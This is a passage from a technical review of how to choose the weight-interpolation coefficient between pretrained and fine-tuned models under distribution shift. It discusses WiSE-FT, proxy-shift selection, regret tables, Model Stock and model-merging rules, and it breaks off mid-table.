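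Wrong labels can also reverse the slope. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to the label. With clean labels, in-distribution and shifted accuracy rose together. When the researchers corrupted each label with probability 0.5 and trained until the networks fitted every training example, higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower shifted accuracy. When training stopped short of a perfect fit, the relation was still positive but weaker.

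Sanyal and colleagues' explanation is that a model memorises wrong labels by using many features that are irrelevant to the task. Each has a small effect, but a shift can push many of them in a harmful direction at once. In their linear model, under certain conditions, the chance that a shift turns a correct answer into a wrong one is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ grows with the number of irrelevant features in use. More data didn't help in their simulations, because a larger dataset with the same error rate contains more wrong labels to memorise. Choosing α by validation score is therefore especially risky when the fine-tuned model fits a visibly mislabelled training set perfectly. A smaller α might undo some of the memorisation, but they did not test interpolation.

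An exception to the line doesn't by itself mean that α should be smaller. Camelyon17 is an exception, yet the fine-tuned CLIP model of Singh and colleagues beat the even mix there on both in-distribution and shifted images. Nor does a line across models mean that the same α is best for both accuracies. On the five ImageNet shifts, in-distribution accuracy reliably predicts shifted accuracy across models trained on ImageNet, but along a single interpolation path the two accuracies peak at different values of α.

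### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests suggest that the line often depends on averaging over a mixed test set. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched the shifted data for subsets on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. On chest X-rays from a hospital system outside the training data, the correlation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy was 0.86 over the full set but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, about 77% of the total. The largest subset with a clearly negative correlation was about a quarter of the images for wildlife photographs and only 6% for sketches of objects.

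Because the search looks for the least favourable images, it is partly expected to find negative correlations. The result is more convincing because the researchers measured the correlations on models they had not used in the search, and because random subsets of the same size kept the positive correlation. The subsets also had some medical meaning, since models that improved overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions. A product used mainly for such patients could therefore have a downward-sloping line even if the line for the whole benchmark slopes upward.

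Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models without fine-tuning, and on the same selected images the correlations were positive, between 0.62 and 1.00. They don't take this as proof of robustness. Both sets of images are shifted data for a model that trained on neither, and some of the models may have trained on both. The comparison also includes only pretrained models, so it provides little evidence about the path between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one.

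*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) treats a positive relation between in-domain and out-of-domain performance as the normal case for language models. Before comparing a model's results on different shifted test sets, the paper subtracts the part that in-domain performance predicts. Otherwise, two test sets might seem to agree only because both follow in-domain performance. The remainder resembles effective robustness, and it is the part that matters when choosing between two mixtures with the same validation score.

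*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studies data pooled from several sources, where the relation between source and label changes after training. Across five training runs, in-distribution performance did not correlate strongly with accuracy on the worst-off group under shift. Five runs are too few to rule out a correlation, but they show that a small lead in validation accuracy may not hold under shift.

*The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) offers a comparison closer to the choice of α. Its results include four methods of fine-tuning CLIP ViT-B/16, among them WiSE-FT, with ImageNet accuracies between 82.4% and 82.85%. Their average accuracies over ImageNetV2, ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R range from 64.7% to 66.6%. WiSE-FT had the highest average, 66.6%, with 82.5% on ImageNet, while the method with the highest ImageNet accuracy averaged 65.5%. On ImageNet-A, however, WiSE-FT was the weakest of the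 four, so the ranking by effective robustness also depends on the shift.

### If the line does hold

The regularity still has strong support on many natural shifts. It holds across repeated data collections, satellite images from later years and images from other benchmarks, and for models as different as random forests and transformers. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that this partly reflects the choice of benchmarks, because most popular ones contain no shift that could expose a model's reliance on misleading clues. They argue that such a shift should break the line. This is a fair objection to treating the line as a general law, but it doesn't establish how often harmful shifts occur in real products.

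If the line holds for a given target and the mixtures also lie on it, the same α gives the best accuracy on both distributions, so choosing α on validation data has zero regret. ImageNetV2 comes close to this. For ViT-B/16, ImageNet accuracy is highest at α values of 0.65 to 0.75, and all of these come within 0.1 points of the best accuracy on ImageNetV2. A developer who expects users to send nearly the same kind of data as the fine-tuning set can reasonably choose α this way, and would gain nothing by giving up validation accuracy for robustness.

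Confirming that the mixtures lie on the line is harder, because it requires testing several values of α on labelled target data. A developer with those results could pick the best α directly. A line fitted to other people's models does not show whether these mixtures lie on it.

Even a very good fit is too imprecise to rank mixtures with similar coefficients. An R² of 0.99 leaves 1% of the variance unexplained, so the typical error is a tenth of the standard deviation across models. If accuracies under distribution shift have a standard deviation of 15 points, that error is about 1.5 points (ignoring the probit transform). By comparison, the ImageNet accuracy of ViT-B/16 varies by only 0.9 points between α = 0.50 and α = 0.95.

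### Weaker rules that survive

A few more modest rules are still useful. They come from combining the published sweeps with the parabola approximation, and none has the broad experimental support that accuracy on the line has.

The table of pairs supports the earlier advice to take the smaller of two α values with equal validation scores, since the smaller one did better on all five shifts for both CLIP models. Two such values lie about equally far on either side of the validation peak, so the smaller one does better if the target's curve is roughly symmetric and peaks at a lower α than the validation curve. In the earlier example of a product that people mostly use at night, the target does not peak at a lower α.

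Near the pretrained end of the path, a gain in validation accuracy is better evidence of a gain under shift. For ViT-B/16, raising α from 0 to 0.20 added 8.1 points on ImageNet and 4.4 points on the mean of the shifts. By the parabola approximation, a small α improves accuracy under shift unless full fine-tuning lowers it by more than 4h, where h is again how far the even mix's accuracy is above the straight line. On the YTBB-Robust video frames, full fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 29.3 points, which is just within the limit of about 34, and the best mixture was only 0.2 points more accurate than the pretrained model.

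The line is more useful for choosing which model to fine-tune than for choosing α. At α = 0.5, CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 5.1 points above ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and 13.9 points above it on average across the shifts. Wortsman and colleagues found that the two accuracies rise together from the weakest CLIP models to the strongest. This comparison assumes that the candidates share their pretraining data and fine-tuning recipe. ALIGN, which had different pretraining data, scored 0.5 points below CLIP ViT-L/14 on ImageNet at α = 0.5 but 1.5 points above it on average across the shifts.

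## Choosing on stand-in shifts, and why the choice may not carry over

In-distribution scores can't show whether a smaller α would do better under shift, but labelled data from another shift can. A developer who expects shifted inputs but has no sample of them can therefore choose α using that data as a proxy. This assumes that accuracy changes with α in roughly the same way on the target and the proxy.

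### Collecting proxies and running the sweep

Records of where each example came from are often enough to build a proxy. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets, including iWildCam, FMoW and Camelyon17, that record the origin, or domain, of every example. The domains are 323 cameras in iWildCam, five hospitals in Camelyon17 and 2,586 users in a collection of product reviews. A developer with similar records can keep whole domains out of fine-tuning and use them as proxies.

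There are four common ways to obtain a proxy:

- Split by place, for example by keeping back one hospital, one region or a group of cameras.
- Split by time, as Koh and colleagues do for satellite images by training on earlier years and testing on later ones.
- Use another source with the same classes, as ImageNet Sketch does for ImageNet.
- Corrupt the validation images with noise, blur or fog, which needs no new labels.

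The procedure is then:

1. Set the proxies aside before fine-tuning, whole domains at a time. A random tenth of the images from every hospital is still in-distribution data.
2. Put at least one proxy away as a test, preferably the one least like the others.
3. Fine-tune, sweep α on each remaining proxy, and choose a value from those curves.
4. Sweep α on the proxy that was put away and compute the regret of the chosen value.

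A large regret in the fourth step means the suite is a poor guide to shifts outside it. The developer can add the test proxy to the suite and choose again, but then needs a fresh proxy to test the new choice.

Koh and colleagues distinguish new domains, such as a hospital absent from training, from subpopulation shift, in which the same domains appear in different proportions. For a subpopulation shift, the developer needs no new data and can draw a separate curve for each group in the validation set, then weight the curves by the proportions expected in use.

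### When the only proxy is the wrong one

Wortsman and colleagues published a full sweep of α for CLIP ViT-B/16, which shows how well each of the five ImageNet shifts would have served as a proxy for the others. Each row of the table gives the regret on all five shifts, in percentage points, when using the best α for one of them. Where several values of α tie for best, the table gives the range.

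| Proxy | α chosen | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.70 | 0 | 4.9 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| Sketch or ObjectNet | 0.40 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.25–0.30 | 3.3–2.6 | 0 | 1.0–0.5 | 0.3–0.2 | 0 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.20–0.30 | 4.5–2.6 | 0 | 1.6–0.5 | 0.6–0.2 | 0.4–0 |

The largest loss, 7.2 points, comes from tuning α on ImageNetV2 and then testing on ImageNet-A. ImageNetV2 is so close to ImageNet that it gives about the same α as ordinary ImageNet validation, so a developer would learn almost nothing new by collecting it as a proxy.

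Tuning α on ImageNet-A and then testing on ImageNetV2 loses only 2.6 to 3.3 points, although α is about as far off as in the reverse case. In the approximation regret ≈ k·(α̂ − α*)², k is about 16 for ImageNetV2 and 47 for ImageNet-A, so the same error in α causes nearly three times as much regret on ImageNet-A. If only one of these five shifts could be the proxy, a harsher one would have been safer than a mild one.

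ImageNet Sketch and ObjectNet both give α = 0.40, which is never more than 1.1 points from the best. ImageNet Sketch consists of black-and-white drawings and ObjectNet of photographs taken in people's homes, so a proxy doesn't have to look like the target. By the parabola approximation, it needs a ratio D/h similar to the target's, where D is the change in accuracy from fine-tuning and h is how far the even mix's accuracy is above the straight line. D is −1.9 for ImageNet Sketch and −3.4 for ObjectNet, in the middle of the range from −13.1 to +9.0.

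### Three ways to combine several proxies

With several proxies, the developer has several curves and needs one α. Let Aᵢ(α) be the accuracy on proxy i, and let Mᵢ be the highest accuracy on that curve. Three rules are natural:

- Best average: choose the α with the highest mean of the Aᵢ(α).
- Best worst case: choose the α that makes the lowest Aᵢ(α) as high as possible.
- Smallest maximum regret: choose the α that makes the largest Mᵢ − Aᵢ(α) as small as possible.

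On the five shifts, the rules give nearly the same answer for ViT-B/16. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Rule | α | Mean of the five | Lowest of the five | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best average | 0.40 | 63.5 | 53.8 | 1.1 |
| Best worst case | 0.35 | 63.4 | 53.9 | 1.7 |
| Smallest maximum regret | 0.40 | 63.5 | 53.8 | 1.1 |
| Fixed default | 0.50 | 63.0 | 52.2 | 2.4 |

For the larger ViT-L/14, a mixing coefficient of 0.35 gives the best average, and anywhere from 0.35 to 0.40 gives the best worst case. A coefficient of 0.40 gives the smallest maximum regret, with no shift more than 0.4 points below its best.

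The rules can disagree more on other suites, because each is sensitive to something different. The best average depends on how many proxies of each kind are in the suite, so adding three more near-copies of ImageNet would shift it towards a larger α. The best worst case depends mostly on which proxy is hardest. For ViT-L/14, accuracy is lowest on ImageNet Sketch at every α, so the other four sets don't affect that rule's choice. Maximum regret compares each proxy with its own best score, which removes the effect of differences in difficulty, and duplicates don't change it. However, it is noisier than the average because sampling error on a single small proxy can decide the result, so a developer with a few hundred labels per proxy may prefer the average.

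All the figures above evaluate α on the same shifts used to choose it. For each shift, the next table gives the α obtained by applying each rule to the other four, followed by the regret of that α on the held-out shift.

| Held-out shift | Best average | Best worst case | Smallest maximum regret | Regret of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.30: 2.6 | 0.35: 1.7 | 0.35: 1.7 | 0.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.40: 0.5 | 0.35: 0.2 | 0.40: 0.5 | 1.4 |
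| Sketch | 0.35: 0.2 | 0.25–0.30: 1.0–0.5 | 0.40: 0 | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 0.35–0.40: 0.1–0 | 0.35: 0.1 | 0.40: 0 | 0.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.40: 0.8 | 0.40: 0.8 | 0.45: 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Average regret | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Four labelled proxies therefore reduce the average regret by only 0.2 to 0.3 points compared with using 0.5 and no proxies. The comparison slightly favours 0.5, because Wortsman and colleagues recommended that value after seeing results on these same test sets. Proxies should help more for a model like BASIC-L, for which 0.5 is a poor choice under shift. A developer can't know in advance whether 0.5 will suit their model, so a small suite of proxies may be most useful as a check on that default.

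### What the maximum regret covers

The maximum regret of 1.1 points at α = 0.40 also holds for any blend of the five shifts. Suppose that a share wᵢ of the target inputs resembles proxy i. Target accuracy is then the weighted sum of the Aᵢ(α). No single α can beat Mᵢ on any part of the blend, so

regret(α̂) ≤ Σ wᵢ·(Mᵢ − Aᵢ(α̂)) ≤ maxᵢ (Mᵢ − Aᵢ(α̂)).

If a product receives only sketches, renditions and household photographs like those in the suite, it loses at most 1.1 points from the choice of α, apart from sampling error. This holds for any mixture of the three, so the developer doesn't need to know their shares.

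The derivation has no term for inputs that resemble none of the proxies. For example, when ImageNetV2 is held out, α = 0.35 has a maximum regret of only 0.3 points on the other four shifts but a regret of 1.7 points on ImageNetV2. A small maximum regret means that one α is close to the best for every proxy, which can happen because the proxies share a bias. Here, fine-tuning had lowered accuracy on all four proxies, so every rule gave an α that was too small for ImageNetV2, where fine-tuning had raised accuracy.

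This suggests a way to check a suite's breadth with little compute. Evaluating the pretrained and fine-tuned models on each proxy gives D. If fine-tuning raised accuracy on some proxies and lowered it on others, the suite covers a wider range of best coefficients than if D always has the same sign. The target's best coefficient may still fall outside that range.

### Experiments that tuned on shifted data

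Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ways of choosing settings in DomainBed, their collection of domain generalisation tests. One method pools validation data held back from all the training domains. Another leaves out each training domain in turn, trains on the rest and scores the model on the missing domain, then retrains on all the domains with the settings that had the best average score. They also included selection on labelled test data as a reference. Leaving domains out generally produced less accurate models than using the pooled validation set, which is evidence against proxies. This may be because each trial trains on fewer domains than the final model, so the settings suit a slightly different problem. The objection is weaker for α if the proxies come from outside the fine-tuning data, because different values of α can then be tested without retraining.

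Choi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *AutoFT*, found an advantage for shifted validation data. Their method searches over fine-tuning settings rather than values of α. These settings are the weights of nine loss terms and penalties, the learning rate, the weight decay and the random seed. On most datasets it runs 500 trial fine-tunings of 10 to 100 steps each, and scores each trial on up to 1,000 labelled examples from a shifted dataset. It then fine-tunes fully with the best settings.

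For iWildCam, WILDS provides one validation set from the training cameras and another from different cameras, so Choi and colleagues could compare the two. Using the shifted set instead of the in-distribution one raised macro F1 on new test cameras from 35.8 to 38.3 and lowered it on the training cameras from 52.3 to 51.0. The shifted set didn't need to be large. The score on new cameras was 37.2 with 200 examples and 37.8 with 10,000, slightly below the result with 1,000.

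The benefit was much less clear on CIFAR-10. Choi and colleagues chose the settings using 100 examples from one of five sources, then tested on held-out images from CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 93.6%.

| Validation source | Accuracy under shift |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, in-distribution | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-10 with synthetic corruptions | 95.5 |
| CINIC-10 | 94.5 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 94.8 |
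| CIFAR-10.2 | 95.3 |

The in-distribution examples did better than two of the four shifted sources, including one of the two that supplied the test images. Most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning therefore came from the search itself. With 100 validation examples, differences of a few tenths of a point between sources probably mean little.

Choi and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on wildlife photographs using settings found on satellite images. It scored 35.5 on new cameras, barely above the 35.0 of ordinary fine-tuning, so a proxy should at least belong to the same task.

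None of this tests α directly, because Choi and colleagues chose α by in-distribution validation accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning on iWildCam scores 48.1 on the training cameras and 35.0 on new ones, with or without mixing. The chosen α presumably left the fine-tuned model unchanged, so mixing could not help.

### Tuning α for robots in an unfamiliar scene

Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tuned α on a proxy in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*. A robot policy is a model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Their method, RETAIN, interpolates between a general policy and a version fine-tuned on roughly 45 to 100 demonstrations of one task, all from a single setting with small variations. For each task, they prepared three unfamiliar scenes with, for example, different objects, backgrounds or camera positions. They tuned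 α on one scene and used the same value on the other two.

They also fine-tuned each policy in two ways, on the new task alone and on a mixture of new-task and pretraining data. They chose the following values.

| Task | α, new task only | α, with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|
| Wiping a whiteboard, real robot | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Putting a plate in a rack, real robot | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Items into a basket, simulated | 0.9 | 0.9 |
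| Mugs onto plates, simulated | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Pot onto a stove, simulated | 0.9 | 0.7 |

On the real robot's two test scenes, the mixed policies succeeded more than 60% of the time with the plates and close to 80% with the whiteboard. Other fine-tuning methods averaged 30 to 50%, though they reached 70 to 80% in the setting of the demonstrations. The mixed policies did somewhat worse on the test scenes than on the scene used for tuning with the plates, but no worse with the whiteboard.

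The experiment is good evidence for mixing, but weaker evidence that the tuned α carries over. A lower success rate on a new scene may mean only that the scene is harder, which is how Yadav and colleagues explain the larger gaps in simulation. Measuring regret would require a separate sweep of α on each test scene. Each real-robot score also comes from only ten trials. If each trial either passed or failed, a success rate of 80% would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Partial credit reduces that somewhat, but ten trials are still hardly enough to separate the three values of α the researchers tried (0.25, 0.5 and 0.75). They found that 0.5 usually worked well on the real robot.

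The simulated tasks are better evidence for using a proxy at all, because every value chosen there was 0.7 or more. Policies near the pretrained end almost never succeeded because they lacked the new skill. The simulated general policy had also learned from only 5,300 recorded runs in 117 scenes, compared with 76,000 in 564 scenes for the DROID dataset used to train the real robot's policy. A larger α is plausibly better when the pretrained model has less to contribute, and testing in even one unfamiliar scene can show this.

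### Synthetic corruptions and real shifts

The easiest way to make a proxy is to corrupt the validation images. Koh and colleagues warn that robustness to noise and blur need not predict robustness to real shifts, and cite models that withstand image corruptions but not a change of dataset.

In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) tested this on more than 31,000 fine-tuned networks and 172 pairs of training and shifted datasets. They scored each network on clean in-distribution images, in-distribution images with 17 kinds of corruption at five strengths, and real shifted images. They analyzed the scores with factor analysis, which explains many correlated measurements with a few hidden quantities. One factor accounted for most of the variation in accuracy on both clean and corrupted images. Accuracy on real shifted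 images also depended on a second factor, which had almost no influence on accuracy under corruption.

Wenzel and colleagues found that the best predictor of accuracy on one shifted dataset was accuracy on other shifted datasets for the same task, which remained informative after they accounted for in-distribution accuracy. This supports putting effort into real proxies, though the networks differed in architecture and training, not in α. The pattern also varied between tasks. Corruption scores were more informative for models trained on artificial images, such as clip art, and tested on real photographs than for models trained on photographs and tested on artificial images.

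Corruptions did better in Choi and colleagues' experiments, where they were the best of the five sources in the CIFAR-10 test. Choi and colleagues also used corrupted images as the proxy for ImageNet, and their method averaged 61.5% accuracy on the five shifts before any mixing, compared with 54.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. However, the search over loss terms may account for much of that gain, as it did on CIFAR-10.

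A developer can check whether a corruption adds information about α by comparing its curve with the validation curve. If both peak at the same α, the corrupted images are acting as extra in-distribution data and will give too large an α for shifts like ImageNet-A. If the peaks differ, the corruption may be useful, but real shifted data should still count for more in the choice of α.

### New kinds of input and biased training data

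A coefficient chosen on a stand-in shift is more likely to carry over if the model fails on the stand-in for the same reason it fails on the target. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) distinguish two reasons for failure. Some shifts require extrapolation because they contain inputs unlike anything in the fine-tuning data, such as night photographs for a model fine-tuned on daytime ones. Others contain nothing new but expose a bias, such as relying on the background in the earlier example of cows on grass.

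Their main finding is that pretraining helps with extrapolation but not with biases in the fine-tuning data. They first prove a version of this for logistic regression, a linear classifier. Suppose that all the fine-tuning inputs lie in a subspace S, meaning that some directions of variation never occur in them. Each training step adds a combination of those inputs to the weights, so it can change the weights only within S. Training from the pretrained weights w_pre therefore ends at

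w_ft = w* + P⊥·w_pre,

where w* lies in S and depends only on the fine-tuning data, and P⊥ keeps the part of a vector perpendicular to S. The starting weights influence predictions on inputs with components outside S but make no difference within it.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues then tested the idea on altered ImageNet images. Two of the shifts introduced nothing new. In one, a colour tint that had gone with certain classes in training no longer did, and in the other, the classes appeared in different proportions. Fine-tuned pretrained models had almost no effective robustness on these shifts, compared with models trained from scratch. The pretrained models had a substantial advantage on the other two shifts, where the test images had tints absent from training or were upside down.

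The natural shifts fit the same pattern. The researchers trained a classifier to tell ImageNet images from shifted ones, and used it to divide ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R into images that closely resembled ImageNet images and images that didn't. Pretraining helped considerably more on the second group. It hardly helped on ImageNetV2, where the best of 55 pretrained models had an effective robustness of only 1.8 points.

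Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models without interpolating them, so what their results imply for α is an inference. A smaller α seems more likely to help when the target contains new kinds of input, because the pretrained weights have something to add. There is less reason to go far below the validation choice if the target contains the same kinds of input in different proportions. The CLIP sweep offers limited support for this. The best α for ViT-B/16 is 0.70 on ImageNetV2, which closely resembles ImageNet, but 0.20 to 0.40 on ImageNet-R, ImageNet Sketch and ObjectNet. The classifier labelled nearly every ObjectNet image as unlike ImageNet, while ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch each contain many images that resemble ImageNet and many that don't.

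The theorem itself gives less support than it might appear to. Putting w_ft into the interpolation formula gives

θ(α) = (1 − α)·P·w_pre + α·w* + P⊥·w_pre,

where P keeps the part of a vector within S. The last term doesn't contain α. In the linear model, fine-tuning never damages what pretraining contributed outside S, so interpolation has nothing to restore there. It can only change how strongly that contribution counts beside the rest. In a deep network, fine-tuning also changes early layers that process familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike, which may be why the CLIP models lose accuracy under shift and interpolation recovers it.

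A smaller α could also reduce a bias, because within S the formula blends the pretrained rule with the one learned from the biased data. If the pretrained model doesn't rely on the background, a smaller α should weaken the reliance learned in fine-tuning, along with any useful knowledge learned there. It is therefore uncertain whether a smaller α would help with a bias, and a proxy made only of new kinds of input provides no evidence either way.

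Repairing the data addresses a known bias more directly. In CelebA, a celebrity photo dataset, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, and CLIP fine-tuned on it gained little robustness. Cohen-Wang and colleagues made a small replacement dataset by editing photos so that each person appeared with both blond and non-blond hair. Fine-tuning CLIP on 64 of these images gave high overall accuracy, and much higher accuracy on the worst-performing group than the overall accuracy would predict, even though all the images showed women.

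### When the proxy is the test set

Many published results use an α chosen on the same benchmarks they report, which makes the method look better than it would be for a developer who has to choose α beforehand. In the main table of Wortsman and colleagues, the row for the optimal α uses a different coefficient in each column, according to its caption. For ViT-B/16, a row like this combines 82.6% on ImageNet with 80.1% on ImageNet-R, but the mixtures that reach 82.6% on ImageNet score only 73.9 to 76.3% on ImageNet-R.

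The size of the effect depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. The next table gives the average accuracy of ViT-B/16 on the five shifts under five ways of choosing α.

| How α is chosen | Average accuracy under shift |
|---|---|
| Best ImageNet accuracy | 59.8–61.4 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 63.0 |
| Smallest maximum regret on the other four shifts | 63.2 |
| One α, best average on the test sets | 63.5 |
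| A separate α for each test set | 63.9 |

Choosing α with test labels adds 0.3 to 0.7 points over choosing it on the other shifts. That is small compared with the roughly 10 points that mixing gains over the fine-tuned model. The advantage from test labels matters more when researchers compare two methods. If one paper chooses α on the test sets and another chooses it on ImageNet validation data, the first has an advantage of roughly 2 to 4 points even if the underlying models are identical.

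Xue and Xu chose α = 0.4 for their fashion-search model in this way. They defend the choice by arguing that a single number can hardly overfit. They also report that every α from 0.3 to 0.6 beats all the rival models, so the exact value matters little.

If Xue and Xu's ten candidates were unrelated and equally good, the highest score would be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average. The error should be smaller in practice because neighbouring mixtures are closely related, but even an error of that size can decide a close comparison. On Fashion200k, a benchmark of product descriptions and photographs, the chosen model found 28.6% of the relevant products in its top ten results, against 28.3% for the strongest rival. Xue and Xu describe another gap on this measure, of 2.2 points, as small relative to the noise. By that standard, a lead of 0.3 points is no evidence of a better model, and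 the window from 0.3 to 0.6 is also partly a product of noise.

The stronger result is that mixing helped. On Fashion200k, the mixture scored higher than both the pretrained model (26.1%) and the fine-tuned one (24.8%). Xue and Xu could have estimated how well the choice of α carries over by choosing it on two of their three benchmarks and reporting the score on the third. This would have required no further evaluation, because their sweep already contains the scores.

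## Computing the coefficient from the weights alone

Apart from the fixed default, every method described so far needs labelled data. Some published rules compute a coefficient from the weights alone, so a developer can use them without labelled data.

The best-known rule is based on the idea that fine-tuning is partly random. The order of the examples and the cropping of the images differ from run to run, so two runs with identical settings end at different weights. Part of the change in the weights is common to all such runs, and the rest is specific to one run. If the run-specific part is only noise, applying less than the full change removes some of that noise, along with some of the useful change.

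### The best amount of shrinkage

Let τ = θ_ft − θ_pre again be the change that fine-tuning made. Write it as τ = μ + ε, where μ is the average change over all random seeds and ε is what this seed added. The interpolated model applies α·τ, and its expected squared distance from μ is

E‖α·τ − μ‖² = (1 − α)²·S + α²·V,

where S = ‖μ‖² is the signal and V = E‖ε‖² is the noise. The cross term vanishes because ε averages to zero. Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − α)·S = α·V, so the best coefficient is

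α = S/(S + V).

Without noise, α is 1. If signal and noise are equally large, it is 0.5.

This minimises a distance between weights, which is only useful if models closer to the centre, θ_pre + μ, are also more accurate. In *Model Stock*, Jang, Yun and Han (2024) fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet with 50 different seeds and used the average of the 50 models as the centre. Models nearer the centre were more accurate on ImageNet. Even weights made by adding random noise to the centre performed comparably to fine-tuned models, which suggests that the distance itself matters.

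### Measuring the noise with a second run

A single run reveals the length of τ, and so roughly S + V, but not how much of it is noise. A second run with another seed supplies the missing number. In a space with millions of dimensions, the two noise terms are almost perpendicular to each other and to μ, so the dot product τ₁·τ₂ is close to S. If both changes have length l and the angle between them is θ, then

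S = l²·cos θ and V = l²·(1 − cos θ).

For either run alone, the best coefficient is therefore cos θ. It is better to average the two runs first, which halves the noise:

α = S/(S + V/2) = 2cos θ/(1 + cos θ).

This is the Model Stock rule, which Jang and colleagues derive geometrically. With N runs, the noise is V/N and the average of the runs gets a share of N·cos θ/(1 + (N − 1)·cos θ).

Suppose each run moves the weights a distance of 10 and the angle is 60°. The dot product is 50, so signal and noise are both 50. For one run, α = 0.5. For the average of the two, α = 50/75, or two thirds, so the pretrained model and the two fine-tuned models each make up a third of the mixture. The expected squared distance from the centre is 50 for one run, 25 for the plain average and 16.7 for the shrunken average.

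An angle of 60° is realistic. In the CLIP experiment, shrinking the average of two runs reduced its distance to the centre from 9.19 to 7.62. The formulas above then give a share of about 0.69 and an angle of about 58°, averaged over layers. At that angle, a single run would get a coefficient close to the default of 0.5.

The lengths and angles hardly varied between seeds within a layer, which is why two runs are enough to estimate them, but they varied a lot between layers. Bias terms and the classifier had small angles, so they keep most of their fine-tuning, while the attention layers had larger angles. Model Stock therefore computes a separate coefficient for each layer. When Jang and colleagues used one angle for the whole model, accuracy was 79.7% on ImageNet and averaged 46.4% across the five shifts, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning. The layer-wise version reached 80.1% and 48.8%.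 These results mostly support using the rule to set a coefficient for each layer, rather than a single α.

### Model Stock beside WiSE-FT

The main version of Model Stock merges its two runs with the pretrained model after every epoch and then continues training. The table compares its ViT-B/16 results with those Wortsman and colleagues obtained with WiSE-FT. The two groups trained differently, so the table lists each method under its own group's fine-tuned model. Accuracies are in per cent.

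| Model | ImageNet | Mean of the five shifts | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, Wortsman and colleagues | 81.3 | 53.8 | 70.9 | 65.6 | 46.3 | 49.6 | 36.7 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 81.7 | 63.0 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 53.9 | 57.3 | 52.2 |
| Fine-tuned, Jang and colleagues | 82.8 | 56.6 | 72.9 | 66.4 | 48.0 | 51.8 | 43.7 |
| Model Stock | 84.1 | 60.9 | 74.8 | 71.8 | 51.8 | 55.0 | 51.2 |

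Model Stock scored 2.4 points higher than WiSE-FT on ImageNet, but its fine-tuned model was already 1.5 points ahead. WiSE-FT scored 2.1 points higher on the mean of the shifts, although its fine-tuned model started 2.8 points lower. Model Stock did better on ImageNetV2 and worse on the other four shifts, especially ImageNet-R. Its balance between the two scores is closer to that of a WiSE-FT mixture at α = 0.7, which scored 82.6% on ImageNet and 60.6% on the mean of the shifts. With longer training and stronger image augmentation, Model Stock reached 85.2% on ImageNet, but its mean on the shifts fell to 58.5%.

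For ViT-B/32, the method averaged 51.0% under shift, the same as Oh and colleagues got by choosing α on ImageNet validation data. Their checkpoints were different, so the match may be a coincidence.

### Rules for merging several fine-tuned models

Two later rules set coefficients for a different problem, in which a developer combines models fine-tuned on different tasks. Si, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *NAN*, start from linear regression. If Wᵢ is the best solution for task i and Xᵢ holds that task's inputs, the best joint solution for two tasks is

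W = (A₁ + A₂)⁻¹·(A₁W₁ + A₂W₂), with Aᵢ = XᵢᵀXᵢ.

For normalised inputs that vary about equally in all directions, Aᵢ is roughly proportional to the number of examples nᵢ, so each model should count in proportion to its training data. People who download models often don't know nᵢ. Si and colleagues assume that models trained on more data have weights with lower variance, and use the length of the weight vector as a stand-in:

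αᵢ = (1/‖Wᵢ‖)/Σⱼ(1/‖Wⱼ‖).

The variance argument implies using the squared length, but the method uses the length itself to keep the coefficients from differing too widely. When merging many models, it also multiplies the result by half the number of models.

Task arithmetic adds the models' weight changes to the pretrained model. Adding NAN to this method raised average accuracy on eight image tasks from 69.1% to 70.7%. For two versions of LLaMA2-13B, the average rose from 46.0 to 48.5, entirely because of an 11.4-point gain on school mathematics. None of these benchmarks tests performance under distribution shift.

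Sui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CORAM*, address the opposite of too much noise. When the changes made by N models are unrelated and equally long, their average is shorter than each of them by a factor of √N. In Model Stock, what cancels is noise. Here it is what the models learned about their separate tasks, so CORAM makes the merged change longer again by multiplying it by

λ = κ·√N.

The constant κ is 1.15 when the models' changes are of similar size and 0.5 when they are very uneven. For five models with similar changes, λ is about 2.6.

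Sui and colleagues also tried other formulas for the scale. The table gives the λ that each formula predicted for Llama-3.1-8B with five fine-tuned versions, Llama-3.2-3B with five, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B with three, in that order.

| Basis of the formula | Predicted λ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the length of the weight change | about 1 | Too small |
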